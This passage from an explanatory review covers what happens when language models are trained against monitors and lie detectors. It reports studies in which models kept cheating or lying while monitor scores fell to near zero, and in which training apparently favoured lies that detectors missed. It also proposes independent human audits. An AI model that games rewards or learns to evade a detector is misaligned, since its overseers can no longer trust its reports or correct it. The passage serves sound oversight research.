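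Wong and colleagues also found that including easier problems reduced cheating. The earlier model of effort would predict this, because honest attempts succeed more often on easier problems. In some of their experiments on medical chat and biography writing, better-designed monitors reduced cheating to its level before training. Training against a checker can therefore work, but developers have to verify that it did.

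When a model is trained against a monitor, a low score from that monitor does not show that the model has stopped cheating. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained a model against one monitor three times, changing only the random seed. The median monitor score ended at zero in every run, but the model cheated in 16 per cent of its answers in one run and 94 per cent in another, a difference that only separate tests of the answers revealed.

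Another approach uses the detector to choose which answers get an expensive review. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated reviewers in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. At these rewards, exposing more than a third of lies should make honesty the better choice. The researchers set their detector to catch 99 per cent of lies, but after training, 14 per cent of the largest model's answers and 34 per cent of the smallest's were lies that it missed. Training may have favoured lies that the detector could not recognise, or the detector may have worked less well on the newly written answers. The detector also flagged far more truthful answers when its own training data differed from the task.

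FaithDetector could lose sensitivity in the same way. If its sensitivity fell below the 60 per cent threshold, agents would start to gain from false claims. A penalty would lower that threshold, but each false alarm would then harm honest agents more.

Developers therefore need a second check whose results never affect the reward. If a person examines 150 randomly chosen reports and finds no overstatement, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2 per cent of all reports contain an overstatement that this person would catch. At ten minutes per report, the examination takes 25 hours. If the developer later trains on those results, it needs a new independent check.
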